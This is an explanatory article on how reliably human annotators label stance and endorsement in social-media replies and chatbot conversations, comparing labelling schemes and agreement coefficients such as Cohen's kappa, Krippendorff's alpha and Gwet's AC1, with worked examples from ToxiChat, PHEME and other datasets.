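# Reliability of human labels for stance and endorsement

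## What does a stance label record?

Stance labelling means reading a text and recording its author's position on a public issue, a claim, or someone else's message. Researchers use the labels to follow rumours through social media and to measure opinion. AI developers need much the same judgment when they check whether a chatbot sided with its user. The people who assign the labels, called annotators, work from written instructions and often disagree.

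During the siege of a café in Sydney in December 2014, a Twitter user reported that two gunmen were holding up to a dozen hostages and that ISIS flags were on display. *SemEval-2017 Task 8* (Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues, 2017) shows this tweet and its replies with their labels. The original tweet is labelled *support* because its author presented the claim as true. One user replied "not ISIS flags", which counts as *deny*. Another asked how the poster knew whose flag it was and whether she could confirm it, which counts as a *query*. Somebody answered that question with "no she can't cos it's actually not", and this reply is also labelled *deny*. A fourth user offered a link to more news about the siege, which is labelled *comment*.

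A stance label is relational: it records the author's position towards a target, which can be another text, a claim or a person. The position can be for, against or neither. An annotator needs to know the target to choose a label, so nobody could label "no she can't cos it's actually not" as *deny* without seeing the thread it came from. An intrinsic label is for a property that people treat as belonging to one text. Toxicity is the usual example, since an annotator can judge whether a comment is toxic by reading only that comment.

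Annotators may need the whole conversation to judge an intrinsic label such as toxicity, even though the question makes sense for a single message. Ritter and Baheti wrote guidelines for annotators reading Reddit threads that ended in replies from older chatbots. The annotators had to judge whether each message was offensive and, separately, whether it agreed with each earlier message. In one worked example, a user mocks Mormons and Japanese women, and the chatbot replies, "They all happen when he's the villain". The reply contains no insult of its own, but the guidelines treat it as agreeing with the opening comment and as offensive to the same people. They give no reason, but presumably agreeing with an insult repeats it. A reply can also count as offensive without agreeing with the comment it answers. When a user wanted to "make everything offensive", the reply "Welcome to Ireland" was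 labelled offensive to people from a region, but as having no stance towards the user's comment.

### The main schemes

The simplest schemes record a writer's position on a given topic. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, gave annotators a tweet and one of five targets, including Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion, and asked where the writer stood. In about 67% of the abortion cases, annotators inferred a stance even though the tweet contained neither the word "abortion" nor the name of either camp. The label also depends on how the target is worded. A tweet insisting that pregnant women are "more than walking incubators" is *favor* if the target is "legalization of abortion" and *against* if it is "pro-life movement".

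Other schemes record stance towards another person's message rather than a topic. *Stance in Replies and Quotes (SRQ)* (Villa-Cox, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes stance in a post as the author's view of a topic, and stance in a conversation as the position an author takes when responding to another author. In *TruthStance* (2026), a dataset of conversations from the platform Truth Social, annotators judged whether each comment was for, against or neutral towards the claim in the message above it. Villa-Cox and colleagues use six labels because they separate explicit denial ("That is a blatant lie!") from denial that a reader can recognise only by knowing what the reply answers, and they split support in the same way.

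For rumours, the target is a claim of uncertain truth, and the four labels from the Sydney thread are common. *Support* means the author backs the truth of the rumour, *deny* means the author rejects it, *query* means the author asks for more evidence, and *comment* means the author adds something without clearly helping to settle the matter. *SCRum-9* (Li, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) uses the four labels under other names for 7,516 pairs of tweets and replies in nine languages, but defines them by whether the reply's author agrees with the source tweet, the message that opened the thread. A source tweet can itself deny a rumour, so someone who agrees with it may be rejecting the rumour.

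None of these schemes has a separate label for a reply that ignores its target, so such a reply goes into whichever category is left over.

| Scheme | Target | Labels | A reply that ignores the target becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammad and colleagues | a topic or person chosen beforehand | favor, against, neither | neither |
| *TruthStance* | the claim in the message above | for, against, neutral | neutral, along with vague and promotional replies |
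| Ritter and Baheti | every earlier message | agree, disagree, N/A | N/A |
| Derczynski and colleagues | the truth of a rumour | support, deny, query, comment | comment |
| Li and colleagues | the source tweet | confirming, rejecting, questioning, commenting | commenting |

Leftover categories collect different kinds of cases. Mohammad and colleagues at first gave annotators separate options for tweets with positive evidence that the writer was neutral and tweets with no clue to the writer's stance. Annotators chose the neutral option for fewer than 1% of tweets, so the researchers merged the two. The merged label, *neither*, therefore nearly always means that annotators could not tell the writer's stance, and it is poor evidence that the writer was neutral. Pilot studies for *ConStance* (2017) suggested that annotators were confusing irrelevance with neutrality, and the midpoint of the scale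 ended up covering both. Derczynski and colleagues also point out that comments on a rumour often carry implicit support, since people who do not dispute a claim may well accept it.

*Hate Towards the Political Opponent* (2021) uses a finer scheme for tweets about the 2020 US election. It labels a tweet *neither* when the target is absent, *mixed* when the writer both praises and criticises the target, and *neutral* when the writer only states facts or recites quotes. Extra labels give annotators more boundaries to get wrong, and they already disagree over the boundaries in coarser schemes. In *Mawqif-XT* (2026), an Arabic dataset with three stance labels, 66% of the disagreements over stance were between *none* and one of the two sides.

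### What an annotator has to identify

In 2007 the linguist John Du Bois described stance as a triangle whose corners are the speaker, another speaker, and an object they share. By evaluating the object, the speaker takes a position and aligns with or against the other speaker. Du Bois called stance "a public act by a social actor" in a definition that *Stance-Taking Functions of Multimodal Constructed Dialogue during Spoken Interaction* (Debras, 2015) quotes in full. Under that definition, an annotator labels what somebody displayed, which may differ from what they privately believe.

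The user who wrote "no she can't" is evaluating an object, the claim about the flags. The other two speakers are the original poster and the user who had asked for confirmation. By judging the claim false, the writer takes a side against the poster, but mainly just answers the questioner. Topic schemes record only the edge of the triangle between speaker and object, and agree/disagree schemes record the edge between the speakers. By the definitions above, rumour labels record how the writer evaluated the claim, although they look like records of who agreed with whom because they are attached to replies.

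The speaker is the easy corner on social media, because, as the survey *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) notes, each post belongs to a user. The object is harder. Liu, Yap and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Computational Stance Detection with Expanded Stance Triangle Framework*, argue that the triangle assumes one explicit object, whereas people online mention several, quote others and leave the real target unnamed. They split the object in two: the explicit object, which appears in the text, and the specified target, which the annotator has to judge. A link of +1, −1 or 0 connects them, so that

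stance towards the target = link × stance towards the explicit object,

with +1 for favour, −1 for against and 0 for none. One of their examples is a tweet whose author believes in science and wears a mask to protect others. The explicit object is mask-wearing, and the stance towards it is +1. If the target is the US health official Anthony Fauci, the link is +1 and the label is *favor*. If the target is "covid is a hoax", the link is −1 and the label is *against*. For "CD Disk" the link is 0. Nothing in the tweet supplies these links. The annotator brings them from general knowledge, and an annotator who has never heard of Fauci will get a different answer from the same words.

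Du Bois and Kärkkäinen (2012), in *Taking a stance on emotion*, treat alignment between speakers as a matter of degree, which the speakers adjust as they go and often keep ambiguous on purpose. A scheme with three labels has to set cutoffs along that range.

### Endorsement and things that resemble it

To endorse a claim is to present it as one's own or as right. Partial agreement can look much the same. Debras filmed pairs of British students discussing environmental questions, and in one conversation a student argued that nuclear power was a valid answer to climate change. His friend first conceded that a lot of anti-nuclear feeling "is really not informed at all", but went on to say that one nuclear accident is already too many. She agreed with a point compatible with his case without endorsing the case itself. Debras attributes the concession to politeness, since speakers often soften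 a disagreement by agreeing first.

Rudeness can also mislead. Further down the Sydney thread, a user asked the poster whether she had actually confirmed the flag or was "talking shit". The label is *query*, the same as for the earlier user who opened with "sorry". *TruthStance* explicitly instructed its annotators to label the substantive position and disregard tone, sarcasm and politeness markers.

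Sentiment, the positive or negative feeling in the language, is also separate from stance. A writer who calls Jeb Bush "the only sane candidate" in the Republican field is expressing positive sentiment but is probably against Donald Trump. Mohammad and colleagues tested how well sentiment predicts stance. For each target, they converted human sentiment labels for the tweets into stance labels, using whichever mapping gave the best result in hindsight. Averaged over the five targets, this scored 53.1 on an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, compared with 40.1 for always guessing the most common stance. Sentiment carries some information about stance, but even perfect knowledge of sentiment isn't enough to predict stance reliably.

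The hardest case is mere mention, where a writer reports a view without adopting it. In another of the filmed conversations, a student reported some geographers' opinion that a country must choose between renewable energy and nuclear power. His voice dropped from about 200 hertz to about 100, he looked away from his friend, and he pulled a face. Then he said in his normal voice that he thought a country could do both. Another speaker kept his usual voice and gestures when he retold a librarian's remarks, which Debras reads as endorsement. Written text lacks these cues, so an annotator must decide from the words alone.

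Datasets have incompatible rules for labelling quoted opinions. Mohammad and colleagues told annotators to choose support if a tweet echoed somebody else's favourable view, in a quote, retweet or news story, even if the tweeter's own stance was impossible to infer. *Hate Towards the Political Opponent* treats reciting a quote as a reason to choose *neutral*. A tweet that only quotes a candidate's admirer could therefore be labelled *favor* in one dataset and *neutral* in the other, even if both annotators followed their instructions. A reader cannot tell from a *favor* label whether the speaker endorsed a view without checking which rule applied.

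### Stance inside a thread

The Sydney thread belongs to a collection from PHEME, a research project on online rumours. Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016) describe its labelling scheme in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*. They applied it to 330 threads containing 4,842 tweets about nine news events. Annotators marked each source tweet as supporting its rumour, denying it, or underspecified. They marked each reply as agreeing with the source, disagreeing, appealing for more information, or commenting. If a reply answered another reply, they also labelled its response to that reply, called its parent. Other labels covered how certain the author sounded and what evidence they gave.

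Zubiaga and colleagues derived each reply's stance towards the rumour from these labels. If the source supports the rumour, a reply that agrees with the source supports the rumour, and a reply that disagrees denies it. If the source denies the rumour, agreeing with the source counts as denial and disagreeing counts as support. For example, if the Sydney thread had opened with somebody insisting that the flags were *not* ISIS flags, the reply "yes they are" would have disagreed with the source and therefore counted as support for the rumour. The rule does not cover underspecified sources.

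It also treats the source as making a single claim. The Sydney poster made at least three, about the gunmen, the hostages and the flags. The user who wrote "not ISIS flags" disputed only the last, but the label *deny* does not record which claim was disputed.

Zubiaga and colleagues warn that multiplying stances further along the thread, from reply to parent to source, fails because agreement and disagreement are not necessarily transitive. In an example from Ritter and Baheti, a user calls a former president the worst there had been until Obama. Another user explains that the former president was a coward over Iran, which the guidelines mark as agreeing with the opening comment. The chatbot objects that the president had no power to act. Because the chatbot disagrees with the explanation, multiplication would make it disagree with the opening comment too. The guidelines give it no stance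 toward that comment, and someone can reject a reason without rejecting the judgement it supports. The rule works for the step from source tweet to rumour because both concern the same proposition, but each later message can introduce something new to agree or disagree with.

A reply can sympathize with another user's doubt about a report without being labeled as denying the report. After the 2014 shooting in Ottawa, a user doubted a report that soldiers were back guarding the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier, and that reply was labeled *deny*. The next user "wondered as well" and had asked someone who would know, but that reply was labeled *comment*.

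### From guideline to gold label

To produce these labels, researchers write a guideline, try it out and select annotators. Li and colleagues gave their annotators a 40-minute training session and then 60 test examples that three experts had already labelled. Mohammad and colleagues hid test questions among the real ones and excluded anyone who got fewer than 70% of the test questions right.

Several people then label each item. Mohammad and colleagues collected at least eight answers for most tweets. Li and colleagues started with two annotators and added a third if they disagreed. Each annotator also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and anyone who gave a score of 3 or lower had to name a second choice or declare themselves highly uncertain. Villa-Cox and colleagues asked for another opinion only when the first annotator lacked confidence, so confident mistakes went unchecked.

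Finally, the researchers combine the answers into a gold label, which later users treat as correct. Zubiaga and colleagues took a majority vote over 68,247 judgments from 233 annotators, whose individual answers on support matched the majority 63.7% of the time. Mohammad and colleagues required 60% agreement and set aside the 28% of tweets that fell short, so their dataset contains the easier cases. Li and colleagues publish all the raw answers and several ways of combining them. In their plain majority-vote version, when three annotators choose three different labels, the gold label is picked at random from the three.

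## How is agreement between annotators measured?

Before combining several answers into a gold label, researchers usually check how often the annotators agreed. The simplest measure is raw agreement, which for two annotators is the share of items they labelled the same way. When there are more annotators, researchers compare every pair and calculate the share that match. If four of five annotators call a reply *neutral* and the fifth calls it *agree*, six of the ten pairs match, so raw agreement on that reply is 60%.

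Raw agreement can be high even when annotators ignore the text. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, consider two annotators who independently give label A to 90% of items and label B to the rest. Both choose A for 81% of items and B for 1%, so they agree on 82%. Stance labels in conversations can be just as lopsided, because many replies take no side.

### Correcting for chance

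Several coefficients try to subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Most have the same form:

score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative score means less than chance. Chance agreement isn't observed directly, so each coefficient calculates it from its own model of how annotators would assign labels, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out.

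Cohen's kappa is for two annotators. It assumes that both label every item at random while keeping to their own usual proportions:

chance agreement = sum over labels of (annotator A's share × annotator B's share)

*Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from a handbook by the statistician Kilem Gwet, works through an example with 100 items and two categories. Annotator A puts 55 items in the first category, annotator B puts 40 in it, and they agree on 75 items overall. The agreement expected by chance is 0.55 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.49, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49), or 0.51.

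Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups of annotators. It pools everybody's labels and assumes that all annotators guess each label at the same rate, so chance agreement is the sum of each label's squared share of the total. It also requires the same number of labels on every item (James, 2026, *Counting on Consensus*).

Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreements instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

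Expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the pool of all labels would differ. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which Meg and Owen label ten items zero or one and disagree on four. Their 20 labels include 14 zeros and six ones, so two random draws would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.44. Alpha is about 0.10, which means that Meg and Owen did barely better than chance even though they agreed on 60% of the items.

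When no labels are missing, alpha for unordered categories is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. Alpha can also handle missing labels and treat some disagreements as worse than others. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for four annotators who labeled 40 statements from group discussions as opposing a proposal, neutral or supporting it. Fleiss' kappa, which treats all disagreements alike, was 0.397. Alpha was 0.558 because it was calculated with the labels in order, so confusing support with opposition counted as a larger disagreement than confusing support with neutrality. This ordering assumes that *neutral* is a midpoint, which is doubtful where *neutral* is a catch-all for statements that don't fit the other two labels.

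AC1 rests on a different idea of guessing. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that annotators know the answer for some items and guess only on the rest. With two categories, a guess is like a coin toss, so it produces agreement half the time. Gwet estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly the labels are spread, reasoning that guesses push them towards an even split. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) gives the general formula for *k* categories:

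chance agreement = sum over labels of (share × (1 − share)) ÷ (*k* − 1)

The sum in this formula equals alpha's expected disagreement, except for a small correction in alpha. With three categories, AC1's chance *agreement* is therefore about half of alpha's expected *disagreement*.

When labels are evenly split, the choice of coefficient hardly matters. For the 100 items in the handbook chapter, alpha and AC1 are both 0.50 and Cohen's kappa is 0.51. The coefficients can differ widely when some labels are much more common than others.

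### A worked example

In ToxiChat, a collection of Reddit threads with replies from older chatbots, five crowdworkers labelled each thread for offensiveness and stance. *Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports 82.8% raw agreement and an alpha of 0.42 for offensiveness, which has two categories. For stance, which has three (*agree*, *disagree* and *neutral*), it reports 85.1% raw agreement and an alpha of 0.22. Raw agreement is slightly higher for stance than for offensiveness, but alpha is only about half as high.

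The two published figures are enough to recover the expected disagreement. Rearranging the formula for alpha gives

expected disagreement = observed disagreement ÷ (1 − alpha)

The disagreement expected from random draws is about 0.30 for offensiveness (0.172 ÷ 0.58) and 0.19 for stance (0.149 ÷ 0.78). Two offensiveness labels drawn at random from the pool would therefore match about 70% of the time, while the annotators agreed 82.8% of the time. For stance, random draws would match about 81% of the time, and the annotators agreed 85.1% of the time.

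Expected disagreement also gives a rough idea of how common each label was. With two categories it equals 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the rarer one. Solving for *p* suggests that about 18% of the offensiveness labels were *offensive*. For stance, merging *agree* and *disagree* into one non-neutral category gives about 11%. Baheti and colleagues do not report these shares, but they do give class ratios of about 1:10 for *agree* and 1:40 for *disagree*, which also imply that roughly 11% of stance labels were non-neutral.

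| | Offensiveness | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement (published) | 82.8% | 85.1% |
| Alpha (published) | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Share of labels in the rarer category | 18% | 11% |
| Pairs in which both chose the common label | 73% | 82% |
| Pairs in which both chose the rarer category | 10% | 3% |
| AC1 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a second annotator confirms a rarer label | 52% | 30% |

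Nearly all the agreement on stance consists of two annotators both choosing *neutral*. That accounts for about 82 of the 85 percentage points.

On the same annotations, the stance labels score higher than the offensiveness labels on AC1 but lower on alpha. AC1's chance agreement is 0.30 for offensiveness, which gives a score of about 0.76, and about 0.095 for stance, which gives about 0.84. A researcher who reported only one of the two coefficients would therefore reach a conclusion about which labels are more reliable that depended on the choice of coefficient.

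The last row of the table answers a more practical question. Suppose one annotator has marked a message as offensive. How likely is it that another annotator, chosen at random, did the same? The calculation is

2 × pairs in which both chose the rarer category ÷ (2 × those pairs + split pairs)

By this calculation, a second annotator would confirm an offensive label about 52% of the time, but a non-neutral stance label only about 30% of the time. The stance figure is slightly too low because the calculation treats every mismatch as one between a neutral and a non-neutral label, and a few were probably between *agree* and *disagree*. Even so, anyone using one annotator's labels to find replies that took a side should expect a second annotator to reject most of those labels.

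### The prevalence paradox

Gwet developed AC1 because kappa can be very low even when annotators agree on almost everything. In one of Gwet's examples, two annotators classify 125 people by whether they have a trait. They agree that 118 people have it and disagree on the other seven. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but the pooled version of kappa is −0.03. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox because it arises when one category is much more common than the other.

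Cohen's kappa can be exactly zero even when annotators agree on most items. If one annotator gives every item the same label, observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the share of items the other annotator gave that label, so their difference is zero. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms discussed on social media, obtained kappas of 0.000 in this way when two people checked its results. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for one attribute on which annotators agreed in 13 of 14 cases.

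A more general argument for AC1 starts from Gwet's hypothetical annotators, who are equally accurate whether or not an item has the trait. As the trait becomes rarer, their raw agreement stays constant but their kappa falls. For example, two annotators who each judge 95% of items correctly would agree on 90.5% of items. By Gwet's formula, their kappa would be 0.81 if half the items had the trait but only 0.45 if one in twenty did. The annotators are no less skilled in the second case, so a lower score seems unfair. AC1 would be 0.81 in the first case and 0.89 in the second.

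*Multi-Label Agreement* also cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. For stance labels, Zhang (2026), in *When Annotators Agree but Labels Disagree*, chose AC1 over alpha and kappa because of the paradox, and reported raw agreement alongside AC1.

Vach and Gerke reply that a good coefficient should fall as labels become more lopsided, because chance agreement becomes more likely, but AC1 rises. They describe two annotators who each label 90% of items positive and disagree as often as those proportions allow, which leaves a raw agreement of 80%. Cohen's kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

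The same problem affects ToxiChat, where AC1 for stance is high mainly because *neutral* is so common. If annotators had drawn their stance labels at random in the inferred proportions, AC1 would have been about 0.79, compared with the actual 0.84. For offensiveness, random labels would have scored about 0.58, compared with the actual 0.76.

The two sides are partly measuring different things, one the annotators' skill and the other the trustworthiness of their labels. In the example with 95% accuracy and a rare trait, the annotators are as skilled as before, but their positive labels are much less trustworthy. Out of 1,000 items, 50 have the trait, and an annotator correctly marks about 47 of them. The annotator also wrongly marks 5% of the other 950, or about 47 more, so about half the positive labels are wrong. Kappa's fall from 0.81 to 0.45 reflects a real loss for anyone who needs the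 positive labels, even though it describes the annotators' skill poorly.

Gwet's own example of 125 people can support either side. The two annotators agreed on 94.4% of cases, which Gwet takes as a sign of high reliability. But in the other seven cases only one of them gave a negative label, so they never agreed on a negative. The labels would be useless for a study meant to find people without the trait. With so few negative cases, though, neither coefficient can show much about how well the annotators would recognise such people in general.

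AC1's model of guessing is also a poor fit for stance. Its estimate of how often annotators guessed falls as the labels become more lopsided. But annotators who are unsure about a reply may well choose *neutral* rather than pick a label at random, so uncertainty itself can make the labels more lopsided and raise AC1. For stance labels that are mostly neutral, alpha together with agreement on the rarer labels is more informative than AC1 alone. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could have a separate role, with its own scale for interpreting the scores.

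AC1 should not be interpreted on kappa's scale. Landis and Koch proposed verbal grades for kappa, such as "fair" for 0.21 to 0.40 and "almost perfect" for anything above 0.80 (listed in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*). They acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary. The ToxiChat stance labels would be "fair" by alpha and "almost perfect" by AC1 if these grades were applied to both coefficients.

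### What a paper should report

The most useful thing to publish is a full table of how often annotators gave each combination of labels to the same item. Readers can use it to calculate raw agreement, agreement on each label, the label shares and all the coefficients. For stance, it also shows whether annotators confused *agree* with *neutral*, which may reflect different thresholds, or *agree* with *disagree*, which means they read the reply in opposite ways. No single coefficient for unordered labels distinguishes these two kinds of confusion.

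*Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), though from another field, is a good model for reporting agreement. Its annotators decided whether newspaper articles expressed uncertainty about economic policy. The paper gives raw agreement (87.5%), Cohen's kappa (0.74), AC1 (0.76), the share of positive articles (61%) and the full tables. Kappa and AC1 are close because the categories are fairly balanced.

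The Polish paper also gives confidence intervals, which show how much a score might change with another sample. For one pair of annotators, who shared 40 articles, kappa was 0.47 with an interval from 0.16 to 0.73, so the true figure could be close to chance or quite high. James recommends reporting such intervals, along with label imbalance and patterns of disagreement. James also cites a review of 591 datasets by Klie and colleagues, which found that many papers report kappa-type scores without accounting for imbalance or sample size.

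Papers should also name the exact coefficient and say whether it treats the labels as ordered, since that choice may explain much of the gap between 0.397 and 0.558 in the study by Goyal and colleagues. They should also say that these scores describe individual annotators, because a gold label that combines several answers can be more reliable than any one of them.

### Agreement and validity

Measuring agreement can reveal some labeling errors, but it can't establish that labels are valid, meaning that they measure what they are meant to measure. If every reply in ToxiChat had exactly one correct stance label, each pair of mismatched labels would contain at least one mistake, so at least 7% of the labels would be wrong. The true proportion could be much higher, because annotators who make the same mistake agree with each other.

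Instructions can lead annotators to make the same mistakes. James notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines may lead to high agreement. If the rule were that every reply containing "yes" supports the message above it, annotators would agree almost perfectly while mislabelling "yes, and pigs can fly". The conflicting rules on quotation are a more realistic example. Two teams following different rules could each reach an alpha of 1, but they could not both be right about whether the writer endorsed the view.

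Low agreement can result from ambiguous replies as well as careless annotation, since two careful readers may each have a reasonable interpretation. James therefore advises researchers to publish examples of ambiguous cases and to compare labels with some external reference. For stance, that reference could be the writer's own account of what the reply meant. But if stance is a public act, as Du Bois holds, the writer's private intention would not settle what the reply conveyed.

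## Are stance labels less reliable than toxicity labels?

Whether stance labels are less reliable than toxicity labels depends heavily on what the stance is towards and on how many of the texts take a side. Annotators might agree less about the stance of a reply than about its toxicity, because to label stance they have to understand two messages and how they connect. In ToxiChat, the same crowdworkers labelled the same threads for both, and they agreed less about stance, at least by Krippendorff's alpha. In other studies, annotators labelled stance alongside sentiment, sarcasm or how certain a writer sounded, and they agreed about stance roughly as well as about the other labels, or better.

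Scores from separate datasets cannot settle whether stance labels are less reliable than toxicity labels, because the annotators had different texts, instructions and training. Taken alone, the scores suggest that toxicity is harder to label reliably. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a dataset of toxic language, reports an alpha of 0.56 for toxicity after three rounds of annotator training, and lists scores of 0.46, 0.51 and 0.64 from earlier datasets. *A Context-Aware Dataset for Stance Detection in Bioethical Controversies on Reddit* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an average alpha of 0.82 for stance.

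Changing the annotators alone can shift an agreement score by more than the 0.20 gap between the two labels in ToxiChat. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches with the same guidelines, and the paper attributes most of the variation to who annotated each batch. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators reached an AC1 of 0.62 on whether a text expressed stigma. When a newcomer joined two of them for the next round, AC1 fell to 0.22. The newcomer found stigma in 67% of the texts, while the other two found it in 30% and 25%.

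Intrinsic labels also vary greatly in reliability. Four annotators labelled the same 158 segments of Punjabi songs for *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026). Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.84 for profanity, 0.65 for toxicity and 0.25 for sentiment. Whether a kappa of 0.5 for stance looks good or poor therefore depends on which of these labels it is compared with.

### Same annotators, same texts

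A fairer comparison uses studies in which the same people labelled several properties of the same texts. ToxiChat, *Mawqif-XT* and the PHEME rumour threads meet that condition, as does part of *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (Khare, Shin and Singhal, 2026), a study of Reddit arguments about six crises between the two countries.

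| Study | Annotators | Label | Options | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baheti and colleagues (ToxiChat) | five per thread | offensiveness | 2 | alpha 0.42 |
| | | stance towards each earlier message | 3 | alpha 0.22 |
| Khare and colleagues | two per comment | sentiment | 3 | kappa 0.541 |
| | | stance towards India | 3 | kappa 0.535 |
| | | stance towards Pakistan | 3 | kappa 0.579 |
| *Mawqif-XT* | three per tweet | stance towards a topic | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.564 |
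| | | sentiment | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.485 |
| | | sarcasm | 2 | Fleiss' kappa 0.526 |
| Zubiaga and colleagues (PHEME), source tweets | 233 in total | support for the rumour | 3 | 81.1% match the majority |
| | | certainty | 3 | 68.8% |
| | | evidence | 7 | 74.9% |
| Zubiaga and colleagues (PHEME), replies | the same 233 | response to the source | 4 | 62.2% match the majority |
| | | certainty | 3 | 59.8% |
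| | | evidence | 7 | 58.3% |

The four studies used different measures, so their scores can be compared only within each study. Only ToxiChat directly compares stance labels with offensiveness labels.

### ToxiChat

Baheti and colleagues collected 2,000 Reddit threads, half at random and half because a classifier predicted that the last comment was offensive. They then added replies to each thread from two chatbots, DialoGPT (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), which were far less coherent than current systems. Five crowdworkers labelled each thread for offensiveness and stance. They judged each message's stance towards every earlier message, so a thread of five messages needed five offensiveness labels but ten stance labels.

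Annotators agreed less about the chatbots' replies than about the human ones:

| | Offensiveness (alpha) | Stance (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Chatbot replies | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Baheti and colleagues think this is because the chatbots wrote more incoherent replies. Annotators marked about 25% of DialoGPT's replies and 12.5% of GPT-3's as implausible in context, and it is hard to tell whether a reply that makes no sense agrees with anything. This explanation is reasonable, but it does not account for the lower agreement on stance than on offensiveness. The alpha for stance was a little under 60% of the alpha for offensiveness on both human and chatbot replies, so incoherence seems to have lowered both alphas by about the same proportion. More generally, the researchers attribute the low scores to the complexity of the task.

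The rarity of *agree* and *disagree* may explain much of the gap in alpha. Only about 11% of the stance labels were *agree* or *disagree*, while about 18% of the offensiveness labels were *offensive*. If about 18% of the stance labels had been *agree* or *disagree*, and raw agreement on stance had stayed at 85.1%, the alpha for stance would have been about 0.50, higher than the 0.42 for offensiveness. That estimate is probably too high, because annotators presumably differ most on replies that might be taking a side, and adding more of those replies would have lowered raw agreement. Still, the lower alpha is weak evidence that stance was harder to read.

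*When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) shows the opposite imbalance, with toxicity labels more lopsided than stance labels. It studies notes that users of the Chinese platform Weibo attach to other people's posts. A language model labelled 200 comments for stance towards the note, with four options, and for toxicity, with two. Its answers matched human labels 78.5% of the time for stance and 80.5% for toxicity, but kappa was 0.69 for stance and only 0.45 for toxicity. The most common label covered 48% of the stance answers and 76% of the toxicity answers, so a match on toxicity was more likely to happen by chance. These figures compare a model with people, so they do not measure how well people agree with each other. They do show that the more lopsided label, whether stance or toxicity, can have a much lower kappa despite higher raw agreement.

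The stance labels may be unreliable because few replies take a side. But knowing this doesn't make the labels more useful for finding those replies, since a second annotator would still reject most of the ones the first annotator picked.

The two ToxiChat labels were also linked. Of the human replies that agreed with an offensive message, 90.7% were labelled offensive. An annotator who didn't notice that a reply agreed with an insult could easily have missed that the reply was offensive too. Disagreement about stance may therefore have lowered the alpha for offensiveness. If so, the gap would have been larger for comments that are offensive on their own.

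Combining the five annotators' answers seems to have removed most of the difference. Baheti and colleagues counted a message as offensive, or as agreeing, if at least two of the five annotators did. They compared these combined labels with those of one careful in-house annotator on 40 threads. The F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91 for offensiveness and 0.94 for stance. Forty threads is a small sample, and if the stance score averages over all the labels, the many easy *neutral* cases would have raised it.

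### Stance towards a country or topic

Khare and colleagues had two annotators label 250 comments for sentiment and for stance towards India and towards Pakistan. The annotators saw each comment with the post it answered. Kappa was 0.541 for sentiment, 0.535 for stance towards India and 0.579 for stance towards Pakistan. The 95% confidence intervals for sentiment (0.43 to 0.64) and stance towards India (0.43 to 0.63) overlap almost completely.

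In the same study, a different pair of annotators labelled toxicity on a different set of 200 comments. Their kappa was 0.477 (interval 0.36 to 0.59), lower than either stance score. Both of these annotators read Hindi or Urdu and knew South Asian politics, while one stance annotator relied on machine translation for the few comments in those languages that needed it. If toxicity were generally easier to label, the better-qualified pair should have agreed more. This result is suggestive at most, because the difference is small compared with the uncertainty and the comments were not the same.

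Khare and colleagues deliberately took more comments from the smaller groups of communities, which helped them avoid the kind of label imbalance found in ToxiChat. They note that this sampling over-represents rare labels and makes a sample harder to label than a random one. A random sample might have had higher raw agreement but more one-sided labels.

*Mawqif-XT* is a clearer counterexample. Three annotators labelled each Arabic tweet for stance and for sentiment, with three options for each. Fleiss' kappa was 0.564 for stance and 0.485 for sentiment. All three annotators agreed on the stance of 63% of the tweets and on the sentiment of 54%.

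Imbalance cannot explain why stance did better than sentiment. The published rates of full and partial agreement imply that two annotators would have matched on about 74% of tweets for stance and 67% for sentiment. Combined with the kappas, these rates imply that chance alone would have produced about 40% agreement on stance and 37% on sentiment. The chance levels are close, and stance is ahead on raw agreement as well as on kappa.

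The comparison with sarcasm is less clear. All three annotators agreed on sarcasm for 80% of the tweets, far more often than on stance, but the kappa for sarcasm was slightly lower, at 0.526. Sarcasm had only two options, and by the same calculation about five-sixths of the labels were the same option, presumably *no*, so two annotators would have matched about 72% of the time by chance. Which label ranks as more reliable therefore depends on whether a researcher uses raw agreement or kappa, as with stance and offensiveness in ToxiChat.

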